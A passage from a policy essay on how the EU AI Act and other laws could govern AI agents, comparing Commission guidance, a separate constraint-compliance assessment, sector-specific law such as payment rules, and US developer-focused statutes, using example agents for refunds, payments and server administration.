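The European Commission has so far preferred to apply the Act as it stands. It says its AI Office is monitoring agents and will consider strategies for dealing with their risks "if need be". The Parliament and the Council could have added a high-risk category for agents in 2026 but did not.

Gardhouse and Oueslati's think tank, The Future Society, began from a similar position. Its analysis, presented in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), matches possible safeguards for agents to articles of the Act and divides responsibility among model developers, system providers and deployers. *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents* (Werner, 2025) describes the resulting report as a call for the EU to explain how the Act applies.

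Some industry advice already combines purpose and action. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, published by AAIF, an industry foundation for open agent software, tells developers that their duties depend on an agent's intended use but that they should also map its actions and access. In its example, an agent refunds a customer, and the company may later have to show which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. The advice is sensible, but AAIF presents planning for such questions as necessary under the AI Act, which requires little of it for a refund agent outside the high-risk class.

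The Commission can issue guidance before December 2027, which is a considerable advantage over legislation. It can include examples of products that companies sell and revise the examples as agents change. The 2026 amendment extended the Commission's task of writing guidelines to deployers' duties under Article 26, so the Commission could explain what the retailer should check before giving C another tool.

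But guidance can only interpret existing duties. Even under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, D stays outside the high-risk class if its provider consistently describes it narrowly. A reading that made D high-risk because of its permissions would have little basis in Article 6, and a provider could challenge it in court.

### A separate assessment for agents

Faroldi proposes an alternative: a separate assessment track that measures how often an agent breaks set constraints. This is attractive because a provider could improve the result only by making the agent behave better, not by rewriting its marketing material.

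The main drawback is the amount of new work. The standards bodies have not finished the ordinary standards for high-risk systems, and this track would need new measurements, test environments and people who know how to use them. It would also need a legal definition of an agent. If the definition covered only systems that act without approval, a provider could avoid the track by adding an approval button that users click without reading.

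Faroldi would allow the new measures to apply "alongside or in place of" the method based on intended purpose. Standards could probably add them alongside it, but replacing it would require an amendment, because Article 9 itself refers to the intended purpose. In either case, Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, so a separate track built on it would cover C but not B and D, the agents for which constraints on actions seem most useful. To include them, the legislature would also have to change Article 6.

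### Relying on laws about the act itself

A regulator could also rely on the laws that already govern payments, personal data or dismissals instead of classifying AI systems. A bank's duty to authenticate a payment does not depend on who or what initiates it, so nobody needs to decide whether the AI system is an agent or what its purpose is. The authorities that enforce these laws also know their fields; financial regulators, for example, have dealt with payment fraud for much longer than any authority has dealt with AI agents.

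The EU chose a version of this approach for machinery in 2026. The amendment moved most of the AI rules for machines from the AI Act to machinery law. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect those in the Act. Payment law could likewise include a few rules for agents, for example on how a company delegates a spending limit and who can withdraw it.

The main drawback, which Reed and colleagues raise, is that users are responsible for risks they may be unable to see or control. The laws also overlap. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has to comply with data protection, financial, consumer credit and equality law as well as the AI Act, and these laws apply different tests to the same system. If the bank finds a bias while monitoring the system for one regulator, another can use the finding as evidence of a breach, which gives the bank a reason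 not to monitor too closely.

Laws about acts can also leave gaps when they assume that a particular kind of business performs the act. Reed and colleagues give the example of an investigation into the platform X by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom could examine whether X had protected its users from encountering illegal AI-generated images, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service had created them.

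Gardhouse and colleagues partly support this position. They want rules to address the tools, permissions and interfaces that surround an agent, and they look to contract, tort and financial law for ways to do this. They also recommend pooling the information that companies must already report, for instance in the AI Office, and giving regulators continuing insight into how agents behave. One of their reasons is that the Act hardly regulates companies that make tools for agents, because these companies are neither model providers nor system providers. They explain convincingly what is missing, but they leave the study of those other laws to future work and do not say who should have to approve B's payments.

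Laws in California and New York take another approach, attaching duties to large AI developers instead of to particular systems. This avoids the question of an agent's purpose, but smaller companies fall outside the rules. In the example, the model's developer might have duties, while the software company that sells D would probably have none.

These positions are compatible, and each suits a different part of the example. Guidance and better standards could help most with C, which the Act already covers, and payment law is the natural place for rules about B. D is harder, because no sector's law governs the maintenance of an ordinary company's servers, and the existing security rules are about attackers. A short addition to the AI Act could require providers of agents with administrator rights to build in permission limits, approval steps and logs, and require deployers to keep them switched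 on. Defining when these requirements apply would be the difficult part, because an agent that can operate a browser gains administrator rights as soon as an employee logs in to the right page, even if nobody has given it an administrator tool.
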